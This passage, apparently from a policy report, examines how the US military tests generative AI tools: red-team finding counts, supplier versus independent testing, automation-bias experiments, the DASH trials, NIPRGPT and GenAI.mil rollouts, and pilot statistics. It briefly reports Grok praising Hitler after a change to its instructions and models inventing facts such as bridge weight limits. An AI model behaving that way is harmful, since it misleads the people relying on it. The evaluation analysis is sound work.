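The only type of finding the Pentagon disclosed was bias "related to demographics". It did not say how many of the 800 findings were factual errors, how many could have hurt a patient, or how they were divided among the three models. Humane Intelligence does not seem to have published its own report on the pilot, and the pilot is not among the three exercises that Kennedy and colleagues describe.

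The department planned to turn the findings into benchmark datasets for judging future suppliers, use them in its policies on generative AI, and write a playbook so that other parts of the Pentagon could run similar exercises. The datasets may be the most valuable, since testers can reuse them on every new model. It is unclear whether the datasets or the playbook ever reached the people who buy and test these tools.

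### What a count of findings means

One confirmed finding proves that a failure is possible. If the advisory chatbot recommends a dangerous dose even once, a hospital may reasonably require a pharmacist to check every dose.

A total of 800 findings is harder to interpret, because it depends on the testing as well as the chatbot. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in every thousand attempts. If 200 people make 20 attempts each, they should expect about four dangerous answers. If they make 200 attempts each, they should expect about 40, even though the chatbot is no worse. A larger prize, a longer exercise or more skilful testers would also raise the total. In the 2024 bounty, one determined person submitted 150 findings.

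The Pentagon has not said how many attempts the medical volunteers made. Eight hundred findings in 1,600 attempts would be alarming, but 800 in 80,000 might be rather good. Some findings may also be repeats, because 200 people working separately will often find the same fault. The release calls them "potential" vulnerabilities, so it is unclear how many anyone confirmed.

Chang and colleagues provide an example of a fuller report. Eighty clinicians, students and engineers wrote 376 prompts, each of which was eventually given to four versions of ChatGPT, producing 1,504 answers. Six medically trained reviewers judged 303 of the answers (20.1 percent) inappropriate. About half of these contained a factual error, a third were biased and roughly a quarter could have harmed a patient if followed; some had more than one fault. For summarising text, the task closest to the military pilot, the rate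 of inappropriate answers was 22.7 percent.

The participants were trying to expose faults, so 20.1 percent is not the rate a hospital would see. Staff who just want their notes summarised would ask different questions, and their rate could be much lower, or higher for some task that nobody thought to try. To estimate it, testers would have to grade responses to a random sample of real requests.

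Red-teamers can estimate how many faults they have missed if two teams work separately. Suppose one team finds 40 faults in the planning assistant, the other finds 30, and 20 faults appear on both lists. The second team found half of the faults the first team found, so it probably found about half of all the faults, which puts the total near 60. Together the teams found 50, so about ten remain. The real number is likely to be higher, because both teams will have found the easy faults first. Even so, a commander can do more with an estimate of the remaining faults than with only a count of those found.

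### When the military changes the model

Leading AI developers red-team their public models before release and publish some of what they find, usually in system cards. These mostly cover what members of the public might do with a model, such as seeking help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Much less seems to be public about the versions developers supply to governments. *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of a custom version of ChatGPT, promised "secure, safety-forward AI" and reliable performance. A buyer would still want to see the tests behind those claims.

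A military version of a model may have different standing instructions from the public version, search different documents and connect to different tools. A supplier may train it further on military material, which can unintentionally weaken cautions from earlier training. The supplier may also loosen the model's refusals on purpose, because staff have lawful reasons to ask about weapons. The product also keeps changing after launch. Vincent reported that the Pentagon said ChatGPT Mil would get "additional features sequenced over time".

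No public study seems to have compared red-team results before and after a change of this kind. The nearest evidence is about ordinary updates. GPT-3.5 gave acceptable answers to 279 of Chang and colleagues' 376 prompts, but at least one of three later versions answered 81 of those 279 inappropriately. This is partly chance, since three more answers give three more chances to fail. Failures did not carry over reliably either, as only 12 of the 97 prompts that GPT-3.5 failed also failed on all three later versions. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may fail at very different rates, but relying on an earlier version's pass is probably still risky.

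In the WARBENCH tests, compression sharply lowered one small model's legal compliance, so it may matter more than an update. A red team that had tested only the full version would have learned very little about the compressed one on a soldier's laptop.

Old red-teaming results from a public model are most useful as a list of tests to repeat on the military version. If the public model invents bridge limits, the military version may well do so too. Testers should repeat each test even if the public model passed it.

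### Whether suppliers should test their own products

The case for letting suppliers do the testing is mainly practical. They know how their models work, can look inside them, and can fix faults before any customer sees them. Kennedy and colleagues, who want more outside testing, acknowledge that most people able to red-team at scale work for AI companies. The CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) recommended that the Pentagon rely on commercial products and talent, and do its own research only where these fell short of military needs. But it also recommended including the department's own test teams in its pilots, so the summary is weak support for leaving testing to suppliers alone.

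One objection to in-house red-teaming is that a supplier loses money if it finds a fault serious enough to stop a sale. Even an honest company can spend its effort on the harms it already knows how to fix. Kennedy and colleagues list further criticisms: testers may know too much about the system, they tend to use the developer's categories of harm instead of the users', and team members are often too alike. Humane Intelligence also has an interest, since it organises the kind of public exercise that its staff recommend.

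Heidy Khlaaf is a safety engineer and chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. She argues from engineering practice that independent assessment of a company's claims has always been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems. She was commenting on the four frontier AI contracts that the CDAO awarded in 2025, which she thought had moved faster than proper testing could. Based on public evaluation results, she expected the models to fall short of normal defence standards for critical work.

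Khlaaf's example was Grok, which praised Adolf Hitler after its own developers changed its standing instructions. The example illustrates well how much control a supplier has. It is weaker evidence for independent testing, because an outside team that had tested Grok the week before would also have missed the problem. A rule requiring tests of every change before release would have caught it, whoever ran the tests.

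The two sides are closer than they sound, since hardly anyone wants suppliers to stop testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* urges the CDAO to move beyond vendor-led pilots and enable red-teaming before deployment. A workable division of labor would have the supplier test first and hand over its full records, including the attempts that found nothing. Government testers would then decide which harms to look for and test the version that the forces will use. On classified networks, the government may have to do its own testing because, by Anthropic's account, a supplier cannot see its model once the military has installed it.

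Government testers would also need some independence from the buyer. An unnamed official told Vincent that the department was "moving at wartime speed". A tester who reports to the official in charge of the launch may be no freer to call a model unfit than a supplier that fears losing its contract under the June 2026 presidential memorandum. The operational test office has that independence, but it has only about half the staff it used to have.

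## Experiments on how people use a model's advice

Testing the brigade's planning assistant on its own can show how often it invents a bridge's weight limit, but not how often the staff notice. Staff who check every limit can make even a mediocre model fairly safe, but if they check nothing, they will pass on all of a good model's errors.

Researchers therefore test the people and the model together, usually by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and recording what they do with it. *From Text to Trust* (2025), a study of AI-assisted decisions, measures over-reliance, the share of wrong recommendations that people follow, and under-reliance, the share of right ones that they reject. The tendency behind over-reliance is automation bias, and the one behind under-reliance is algorithm aversion, which means distrusting software that deserves more trust.

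A better model can lead to worse decisions if people stop checking it. Suppose the assistant states 1,000 weight limits. The old version gets 900 right, and the staff check its answers carefully because they have caught its mistakes before. The new version gets 950 right, and the staff check less carefully.

| | Staff accept the limit | Staff reject the limit |
|---|---|---|
| The limit is right | Correct use: 810 with the old version, 931 with the new | Under-reliance: 90 with the old version, 19 with the new |
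| The limit is wrong | Over-reliance: 20 with the old version, 30 with the new | Correct rejection: 80 with the old version, 20 with the new |

The new version makes half as many mistakes, but 30 wrong limits reach the plan instead of 20. The share of limits that are wrong and reach the plan is the model's error rate multiplied by the over-reliance rate, which is 2 percent for the old version (10 percent times 20 percent) and 3 percent for the new one (5 percent times 60 percent). Halving the error rate therefore lets more wrong limits through whenever the over-reliance rate more than doubles. The staff might never notice, because they would also send engineers to far fewer bridges whose limits were correct.

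These numbers are invented, but there is evidence that people do check less. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Whether the lost checking outweighs the better accuracy will vary by tool.

### The aircraft experiment

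Horowitz and Kahn report the best-known experiment on automation bias in national security in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, in 2022, before chatbots were in wide use.

Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten test rounds, in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds for each picture. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst and whether it was right. They also varied whether the adviser had supposedly "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. In a control condition, participants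 received no advice.

People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Their willingness to follow the AI rose and then fell with their knowledge of AI. The estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent at the peak and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it.

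The curve is limited evidence of automation bias, because changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing, and it is reasonable for someone who is guessing to take advice. Researchers also can't randomly assign people a background in AI, so other differences between participants may explain the pattern. The "AI" in the experiment was just a label on a recommendation, whereas a language model can also produce arguments for its answer.

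### Studies with cadets and soldiers

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the original survey who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, the estimates were 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

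Military training may explain the gap, although Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 percent correct in practice compared with 52 percent for the public, and they answered three years later, when AI was more familiar.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 percent of rounds against 4.6 percent). Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. But the advice was no more likely to be right in those rounds, so the cadets were responding to a claim about testing. Staff who hear that a chatbot passed months of security testing might similarly trust its answers more.

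The finding that both groups also rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials is probably misleading. Kahn and colleagues counted everyone who kept their first answer as having rejected the advice. The 516 cadet trials they analysed are about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice, so they seem to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who identified an aircraft correctly and then received matching advice would count as averse to algorithms.

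A much larger military study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), appeared in July 2026. It describes a replica of a real AI targeting system, and its abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduced in *AI for Military Support*, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if many civilians might die. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that more detailed information removed this difference. The team found no automation bias, but he stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

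The result is good evidence against the idea that soldiers trust software more than people. It is weaker evidence that they catch the software's mistakes, because someone who accepts bad advice from both officers and software would show no preference. Closing the gap in trust is an improvement only if the software's recommendations deserve the extra trust.

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports a 2024 Australian experiment with 81 trainee officers. Each watched 12 short clips as the gunner of a remote weapon and decided whether to shoot the person who appeared. Some clips had correct or incorrect labels imitating a computer-vision system, and others had none. The labels made no significant difference, though with so few participants the study could have missed a moderate effect.

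Wrong labels didn't mislead the cadets, which is reassuring, but correct labels didn't help them either. In one set of clips, they made the correct decision much less often when the person carried a camera instead of a rifle, and labelling did not measurably change that. Dobos and colleagues had warned them that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels.

### Language models in staff work

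None of those experiments tested officers working with a real language model. Public evidence on that comes mostly from planning exercises, and much of it has no comparison group. Three officers of a brigade in the 101st Airborne Division described one such exercise for West Point's Modern War Institute. In thirty minutes, an AI tool turned a transcript of the staff's discussion into a first draft of an order, and the brigade completed three full orders in about 23 hours each. No second staff did the same work unaided, so it is hard to say how much time the tool saved or how it affected the quality of the orders.

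Other exercises suggest where models may make mistakes. An experiment at the US Army's Command and General Staff College, reported in Small Wars Journal, used a language model for mission analysis, the step in which a staff works out what its orders require. The model sped up text-heavy work, but people still had to check its output for realism. According to Military Strategy Magazine, Army War College trials with staff officers found language models unreliable at calculation, geography and remembering earlier material, and a river crossing depends on at least two of these.

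No public study seems to have measured how often officers accept wrong advice from a language model, and surveys of attitudes can't replace that measurement. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, studied what makes officers at two American war colleges trust AI for strategic decisions, but officers who say they distrust a tool may still accept its draft when they are tired.

The closest evidence comes from civilians. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study in which 77 people worked with a language model that researchers had made to give plausible false information. The most over-reliant users copied whole paragraphs, didn't read the task properly and accepted false statements even after hesitating. A headquarters could check for this copying by measuring how much of a model's draft appears word for word in the final plan.

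### The Air Force's DASH trials

The US Air Force has published more numbers than most. Since April 2025 it has run two-week trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In these trials, companies build AI tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The tools are not all language models, and the Air Force has not named the companies. An officer said of the first trial that machine support could "dramatically reduce decision time and improve decision quality", according to AFCEA's *Air Force Accelerates Battlefield Decisions With Human-Machine Teaming*. Later trials, including a follow-on called MASH that linked several tools, produced more specific claims.

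| Trial | Task | Speed | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choosing weapons for targets | About 8 seconds for software, 16 minutes for people | Software about as accurate as people |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Drafting courses of action | Under 1 minute for software, about 19 minutes for people | 97 percent of the best tool's plans viable, 48 percent of people's |
| MASH, May 2026 | Three AI tools in sequence | By one captain's account, five or six tasks in the time of one | No figure announced |
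| DASH, announced September 2026 | Work by a joint air and space crew | No figure announced | No figure announced |

In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). One tool's recommendations were valid 70 percent of the time, though a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 percent. In *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, a general told The War Zone that some options were not viable, such as a heat-seeking weapon for a target under cloud. With about 300 solutions per problem, an officer who spent 30 seconds on each would need two and a half hours, far longer than the 16 minutes it took to do the work by hand. In practice, officers would look at only a few, so the quality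 of the result would depend on how the software ranked the solutions.

The DASH 3 figures come from an Air Force press release, *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026). They compare the best of several tools with people, and the release doesn't give scores for the other tools. It also doesn't give the number of plans, so outsiders can't calculate a margin of error.

*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports caveats from John Ohlund, the colonel who led the trial. The organisers had deliberately put the operators under stress and given them problems outside their usual training. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the briefing data so that its software could use it. Ohlund said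 none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. The organisers saw no hallucinations, but they had given the tools a fixed set of documents, and an army at war would have messier ones.

The main comparison in DASH 3 was between plans made by software and plans made by people working alone, so it does not show how good the final decision is when an officer picks from the software's plans, or how often officers would pick a bad one. One participant said that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that her trust grew as she used them. Her growing trust would be a good sign if she could tell which 20 percent was wrong.

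MASH raised a further problem because each tool worked on the output of the one before. If three tools are each right 90 percent of the time and fail independently, the chain is right 73 percent of the time. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the analysis was still under way (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that software in the most recent trial measured crews in real time with and without the companies' tools. Henley relays the organisers' claim that such tools can free up operators' attention (*DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*). Publishing the results with and without the tools would answer much of what is unclear about DASH.

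The team developing the Air Force's battle management system led the trials, and Air Force public affairs staff wrote most of the accounts of them. Human performance specialists from the Air Force Research Laboratory collected data, which makes the trials more credible than a company demonstration. But the organisers want these tools to succeed, and no independent group seems to have checked the results.

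### Is a human in the loop enough?

Armed forces often answer worries about AI advice by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. This is a decent argument. The military participants in these experiments were mostly sceptical of the advice, and the Israelis were most sceptical when civilian lives were at stake. People also know things that the software doesn't take into account, as with the heat-seeking weapon and the cloud.

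But reviewers can only apply what they know if they have their own information about the case. The cadets could see the aircraft or the person with the camera. A commander who knows the area around a river crossing only from the assistant's summary cannot notice that it left out a clinic, however carefully he reads it. Human review is therefore likely to work much better for a labelled photograph than for a summary of a thousand pages, and such summaries are what armed forces most want from language models.

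The experiments also made it unusually easy to stay alert. About half of the advice in the aircraft experiment was wrong, whereas an officer using a good tool may see no mistakes for weeks. Participants had to answer before seeing the advice, and people tend to stick to an answer once they have given it. Most planning tools show the recommendation first. For both reasons, over-reliance in service could well be higher than the 8.3 percent estimated for the cadets.

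Reviewers also make mistakes under pressure. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kreps notes that investigators blamed operators who misread ambiguous signals under stress. Kahn and colleagues describe it as a case of algorithm aversion, because the ship's system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. In DASH 3, fewer than half of the plans that stressed operators wrote were viable. Those operators might also have struggled to spot a machine's bad plan, although checking a plan is often easier than writing one.

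Some harm can occur even when a reviewer makes no mistakes. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that armies have always left many lawful targets alone, partly because they lacked the capacity to find and attack them all. In one illustration, people might identify 100 targets in a year and an AI system 50 in a day. Even if a lawyer correctly approved every target, the total destruction would be far greater. The argument is theoretical, and Shereshevsky leaves open whether armies without such software would show more restraint.

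Keeping a person in the loop is a real safeguard, but its effectiveness varies too much to assume that it will catch most mistakes. Training, time and screen design all affect it.

Training probably helps, though the West Point results are only suggestive. If the curve in Horowitz and Kahn's survey is right, a one-hour introduction could make people rely on AI more, by moving them from knowing nothing to knowing a little. Warning users that a tool makes mistakes is not dependable either. A warning may have made the Australian cadets too distrustful, while *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* cites a randomised trial in which warnings about ChatGPT's mistakes failed. Letting staff catch real errors during training might work better, since they would learn what the errors look like.

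Time pressure seems to increase reliance on advice, but the evidence is unclear. Participants in the aircraft experiment changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined less time with a more obscured picture, and taking advice is reasonable when people can't see the aircraft properly. The number of options may matter more than the time allowed for each. AFCEA quotes Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosts DASH, as saying that humans will always be the final decision-maker but that the number of available decisions is great and growing faster. A commander who wants meaningful review may have to limit how many options reach the reviewer.

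The research on display design is civilian. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), showing sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers and more likely to accept right ones. Explanations helped more with right answers, and they reduced reliance on wrong ones when they contained visible inconsistencies. But in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), when the AI assistant was wrong, people who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict together had roughly half the odds of answering correctly that people with no assistant had. Their odds did not clearly drop when the display left out the verdict. A planning tool might therefore work better if it showed the officer the relevant passages about a bridge and let them write down the limit before it showed its own.

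Prompts that tell users to think harder have less predictable effects. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several such prompts in writing tasks. Users who saw "what if" prompts judged the AI's answers most accurately. Those asked about the assumptions in the AI's plan did worst, even compared with users who saw no prompts. Designers have to test these prompts on users, because one that sounds sensible can make users' judgments less accurate.

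Kreps proposes common rules for acting on an AI system's stated confidence: act at once when it is high, have a person review the output when it is medium, and collect more information when it is low. This would stop allied units from treating the same output differently. But it would also remove human review where staff are least likely to suspect a mistake, so it is safe only if someone has shown that high confidence means high accuracy. She also suggests giving several units identical inputs and comparing what they do, which takes fewer resources and carries little risk. Such an exercise could include a few deliberately wrong recommendations to measure over-reliance directly.

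### What the laboratory leaves out

No participant in these experiments had gone three days without sleep or feared an incoming missile. Fear might make officers stick to a recommendation, or ignore it as the Vincennes crew did, and researchers can't learn which from a survey. They can study tiredness in long exercises, but they can't ethically reproduce real danger.

Most participants also decided alone, whereas a staff officer works under a superior who may want a quick answer. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures could instruct people to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, which a test of individuals would miss. Their experiment also left out errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the system raises no alarm, as could happen when the assistant leaves out the clinic.

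Loss of skill is the hardest harm to study this way. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes and a DASH trial lasts two weeks, but officers may take years to forget how to plan without help. Dobos and colleagues discuss a related worry, "moral deskilling", in which people who hand over ethical decisions lose the ability to make them, but their experiment could not test it. The Polish colonoscopy study could show a decline because the clinics had records of how well doctors did before the clinics introduced AI. An army could create a similar baseline now by having staffs write some plans without a model and grading them.

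## Pilots and staged rollout

In a pilot, a small group uses a tool for real work, which can include conditions that laboratory experiments leave out, such as tired staff and an impatient superior. In a staged rollout, the tool then goes to larger groups or riskier uses one step at a time, and at each step someone decides whether to go on, change it or stop. Early mistakes affect few people, and the tool is still easy to withdraw because hardly anyone depends on it.

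The brigade's planning assistant might go through four stages. The thresholds here are invented, and an army would have to set its own.

| Stage | Who uses it, and for what | What testers measure | What stops the rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Five planners, on old exercises | Invented weight limits and missing protected sites | More of either than in plans written by hand |
| 2 | One brigade staff, on a field exercise | How many planted errors the staff catch | The staff miss more than one in ten |
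| 3 | Three brigades, for real supply annexes only | Serious errors in a random sample of annexes | More errors than in annexes written by hand |
| 4 | All brigades, for full plans, with an engineer checking every bridge | The same, plus how well staffs plan without the tool | A serious error that got past the checks, or a clear drop in unaided planning |

The choice of first users affects a pilot's results. Volunteers are easy to find, but they are probably keener and more skilled than the people who will get the tool later. Exercises have a similar weakness. Kreps points out that they let forces learn quickly from users, but without stress and an unpredictable enemy, they can make a tool look readier for battle than it is.

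The army should write down the conditions for stopping a pilot before it starts. After six months of work, the people who built the tool may start to find it acceptable that a staff misses one planted error in five. For the same reason, the officer responsible for delivering the tool shouldn't decide whether to stop the pilot. Stopping also has to be practical, so staffs must still be able to plan by hand and get their data out of the tool.

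A real pilot can lead to the tool being rejected, because someone has specified in advance which result would end the pilot and has the authority to act on that result. When officials merely call a launch a pilot, they usually judge it by the number of users, which doesn't measure whether the tool's answers are right. People may use a bad tool heavily because its mistakes are hard to see or because they have been ordered to use it.

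### Task Force Lima

The Pentagon began by setting up Task Force Lima in August 2023 to work out where generative AI could be useful and what might go wrong. The task force had collected more than 180 proposed uses by the following February, according to Nextgov's *DOD’s generative AI task force looks for ‘blind spots’* (2024). It eventually analysed hundreds of workflows and sorted them into 15 areas, from command and control to healthcare records. This was mostly a survey of demand, since a list of proposed uses doesn't show how well generative AI performs them.

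The task force submitted a detailed report, but the public version is a three-page summary from the CDAO. The summary warns that leaders should use generative AI only where it is well suited, but it leaves out what would have been most useful to publish, a list of the uses the task force rejected.

The review shaped the Pentagon's next steps. In December 2024 the Pentagon replaced the task force with an AI Rapid Capabilities Cell and planned to spend $100 million on the cell's initial efforts, including $35 million for four pilots. These would run in 90-day rounds with combatant commands and other parts of the department. Two were for warfighting and two for administration, according to the 315th Airlift Wing.

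Radha Plumb, who then headed the CDAO, said the department would spread the technology "if warranted". She wouldn't give a date, because it depended on how the tools performed in testing (DefenseScoop's *Pentagon sunsets generative AI task force, launches rapid capabilities cell*). In principle, then, the department could decide against expanding a pilot. But it doesn't seem to have published the results of any of the four, so outsiders can't tell whether it ever did.

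In its summary, Task Force Lima also called for experiments to give a "deeper understanding of GenAI capabilities and limitations before enterprise-wide deployment". A year later, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil to nearly its whole workforce.

### The NIPRGPT experiment

The Air Force's chatbot NIPRGPT, which opened in June 2024, was the largest trial before that. Its artificial intelligence lead at the Air Force Research Laboratory, Amanda Bullock, called it "a research experiment" and hoped commercial tools would soon surpass it, according to DefenseScoop's *How things are going with the Air Force’s experimental NIPRGPT chatbot*. Planning for a tool to be short-lived is good practice by Collingridge's criteria because it keeps other options open.

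The Department of the Air Force was much less cautious about who could use NIPRGPT. Any airman, guardian (a member of the Space Force), civilian employee or contractor with a department access card could register. The Air Force Research Laboratory's launch statement, *Department of the Air Force launches NIPRGPT*, listed computational efficiency, use of resources and compliance with security rules as key metrics, but did not mention accuracy. The laboratory also promised to collect users' feedback.

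After five months, officials reported that people mainly used the chatbot to summarise and draft documents and to get help with code, and that the department was short of computing power. Most of the other information made public was user counts and anecdotes. For example, an article in Defense Acquisition (2025) describes how NIPRGPT wrote code to automate routine tasks, but a person had to debug the code by hand.

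The Air Force could have learned much more from its NIPRGPT experiment by grading a random sample of a few hundred logged answers and estimating an error rate for each kind of task. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) told users that the system logged and audited all interactions, but there is no public sign that anyone graded them. The FAQ left users to validate the answers themselves, and also told them they could use the system "for operational purposes". So by July 2025 the experiment had become an ordinary working tool, with no published finding that its answers were good enough.

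The clearest rejection of NIPRGPT came from the Army, which was not running the experiment. It blocked the chatbot from its networks in April 2025 over cybersecurity and data governance concerns, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. The Air Force kept the chatbot running until its contract ended on 31 December, shortly after GenAI.mil launched. By then, more than 700,000 people had used NIPRGPT.

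When the Air Force closed NIPRGPT, it gave users about three weeks to move their work and no export tool, so they had to copy or rebuild any material that existed only there (DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*). The Air Force showed that it could withdraw a chatbot quickly when it had another one ready.

A spokesperson told Air & Space Forces Magazine that what the Air Force learned was "foundational" for later requirements and guardrails. No published document shows which lesson led to which rule, though the claim may be true. At least one lesson may have been lost. An anonymous defence official told DefenseScoop that the earlier military chatbots worked well because users could choose which documents to search, whereas GenAI.mil drew on stored web pages unless users changed a setting, which the official called "catastrophic for accuracy". This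 is one person's opinion, possibly influenced by attachment to the older tools, but a short side-by-side test would have shown whether it was right.

### The Marines' trial in the Pacific

The Marines tested a chatbot on intelligence work, a riskier use than paperwork. For much of 2024, about 2,500 service members of the 15th Marine Expeditionary Unit sailed the Pacific on three ships, and those who sorted foreign intelligence used generative AI for the first time. MIT Technology Review reported on the trial (O'Donnell (2025), in *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military*).

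Captain Kristin Enzenauer used the Vannevar Labs tool to translate and summarise foreign news about the unit. The results went to commanders roughly every two weeks, according to the defence company's *Vannevar AI tech used in Pacific* (2025). Captain Will Lowdon used the tool to help draft daily intelligence reports. Both officers found that it made their work faster, but Lowdon added that "we still need to validate the sources", according to Inside Telecom's *US uses generative AI military applications*.

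Their accounts are good evidence that the tool was usable at sea and that they liked it, but not of how many relevant articles it missed or mistranslated. O'Donnell's follow-up, excerpted in OODA Loop's *Phase two of military AI has arrived*, notes that some AI safety experts doubt whether language models can handle subtle intelligence when the stakes are high.

This trial would have been easy to measure. News articles are public and stay available, so two analysts who read the language could have reviewed one week's coverage by hand and compared their list with the tool's. The Marine Corps hasn't published such a comparison, and it is unclear what it did with the trial's results. In January 2026 it chose a different product, GenAI.mil, as its standard platform.

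### How GenAI.mil arrived

On 9 December 2025, Defense Department staff logged in to find a pop-up that read "I want YOU to use AI". Some in one Army office wondered whether their computers had been hacked. In a memo the same day, Defense Secretary Hegseth told every member of the department to log in to GenAI.mil, learn the tool and "incorporate it into your workflows immediately". The department had promised free training, according to SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*, but DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025) reported that users had received no comprehensive guide or formal training beyond a ban on uploading personal data.

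Reactions were mixed. An infantry corporal used the platform to write standing procedures for his company and said it covered points he hadn't thought of. A senior Army official considered Gemini one of the best models the military had given its staff. A reservist got usable 60-day training plans, though they lacked the military's own terms and contained some "AI slop". A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force decided not to use the platform until someone told him which workflows it was for. Others asked whether they could use it to assess the risks of a rifle range, and who would be responsible if a mistake it made led to an injury.

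Most of these people spoke anonymously and DefenseScoop didn't choose them at random, so the article shows the range of opinion but not how common each view was. Still, a staged rollout would have settled the question about the rifle range in advance by listing the permitted uses.

The Pentagon staged the release of its AI tools by the sensitivity of the data, and the agreements for classified networks came about five months after GenAI.mil launched. But a faulty risk assessment can lead to someone getting hurt even if it contains no classified data.

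GenAI.mil passed a million users within two months of its launch. By then five of the six military services had adopted it and the Navy had made it mandatory, while the Coast Guard continued with its own tool (DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* (2026)). No evaluation was published between the launch and those decisions, and some users and experts complained about the apparent lack of rigorous evaluation beforehand. Officials mostly published user numbers and said little about how people were using the platform. Because of Hegseth's order, those numbers no longer showed how many people would have chosen to use it.

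A proposal by Representative Ro Khanna, listed in the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 CITI En Bloc 1*, would have the CDAO report on ways to gather workforce input during and after AI deployment.

### Why small trials miss rare failures

Even a careful pilot can miss a serious fault if the fault is rare, just as a short benchmark can. If each use of a tool fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n uses go well is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is:

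1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the planning assistant fails badly once in 10,000 uses on average, the failure has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a pilot of 1,000 uses and a 63 percent chance in a pilot of 10,000. Even the larger pilot can pass without a failure, because some runs of 10,000 uses will contain two or three and others none.

Staff also have to notice the failure. If they notice only one in ten failures, the chance that a given use produces a failure they notice is one in 100,000.

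| Uses in the pilot | Chance that at least one failure happens | Chance that staff notice at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 95% | 26% |
| 100,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% |
| 300,000 | Almost certain | 95% |

Suppose a generative AI tool fails about once in 10,000 uses and staff notice about one failure in ten. On average, nine failures would pass unnoticed before staff caught the first. A pilot with 10,000 uses would probably end with no recorded failures, and the army would extend the tool to everyone. If a million people then used it once a day, it would fail about 100 times a day, and staff would notice about ten of those failures.

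If engineers and lawyers reviewed enough of the pilot's plans to catch half the failures instead of a tenth, the chance of noticing at least one failure in 10,000 uses would rise from 10 to 39 percent, without adding users. This is another reason not to leave all the checking to users, as happened with NIPRGPT.

The formula optimistically assumes that failures are scattered evenly. For example, the assistant may invent weight limits only for old bridges with foreign markings. A pilot at a desert base would never reveal that, even after a million uses, so the organisers need to choose units that do different work. A failure rate of one in 10,000 may be acceptable for travel paperwork, so the pilot only needs to be large enough to rule out the harm it is meant to test for.

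### Getting a comparison group

Most pilots compare a unit's work before and after it gets the tool. If errors fall, the cause may be the tool, a new commander or a quieter month.

An army that can't give a tool to everyone at once can test it with little extra effort by drawing lots for who gets it first. Suppose 20 brigades want the planning assistant, and five get it each month from January to April. In January, 15 brigades are still planning by hand, and chance alone decided which ones. Graders who don't know which plans involved the assistant can then compare the two groups' work. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial. Because every brigade eventually gets the tool, it is easier to persuade commanders to accept this design than one in which half of them never get it.

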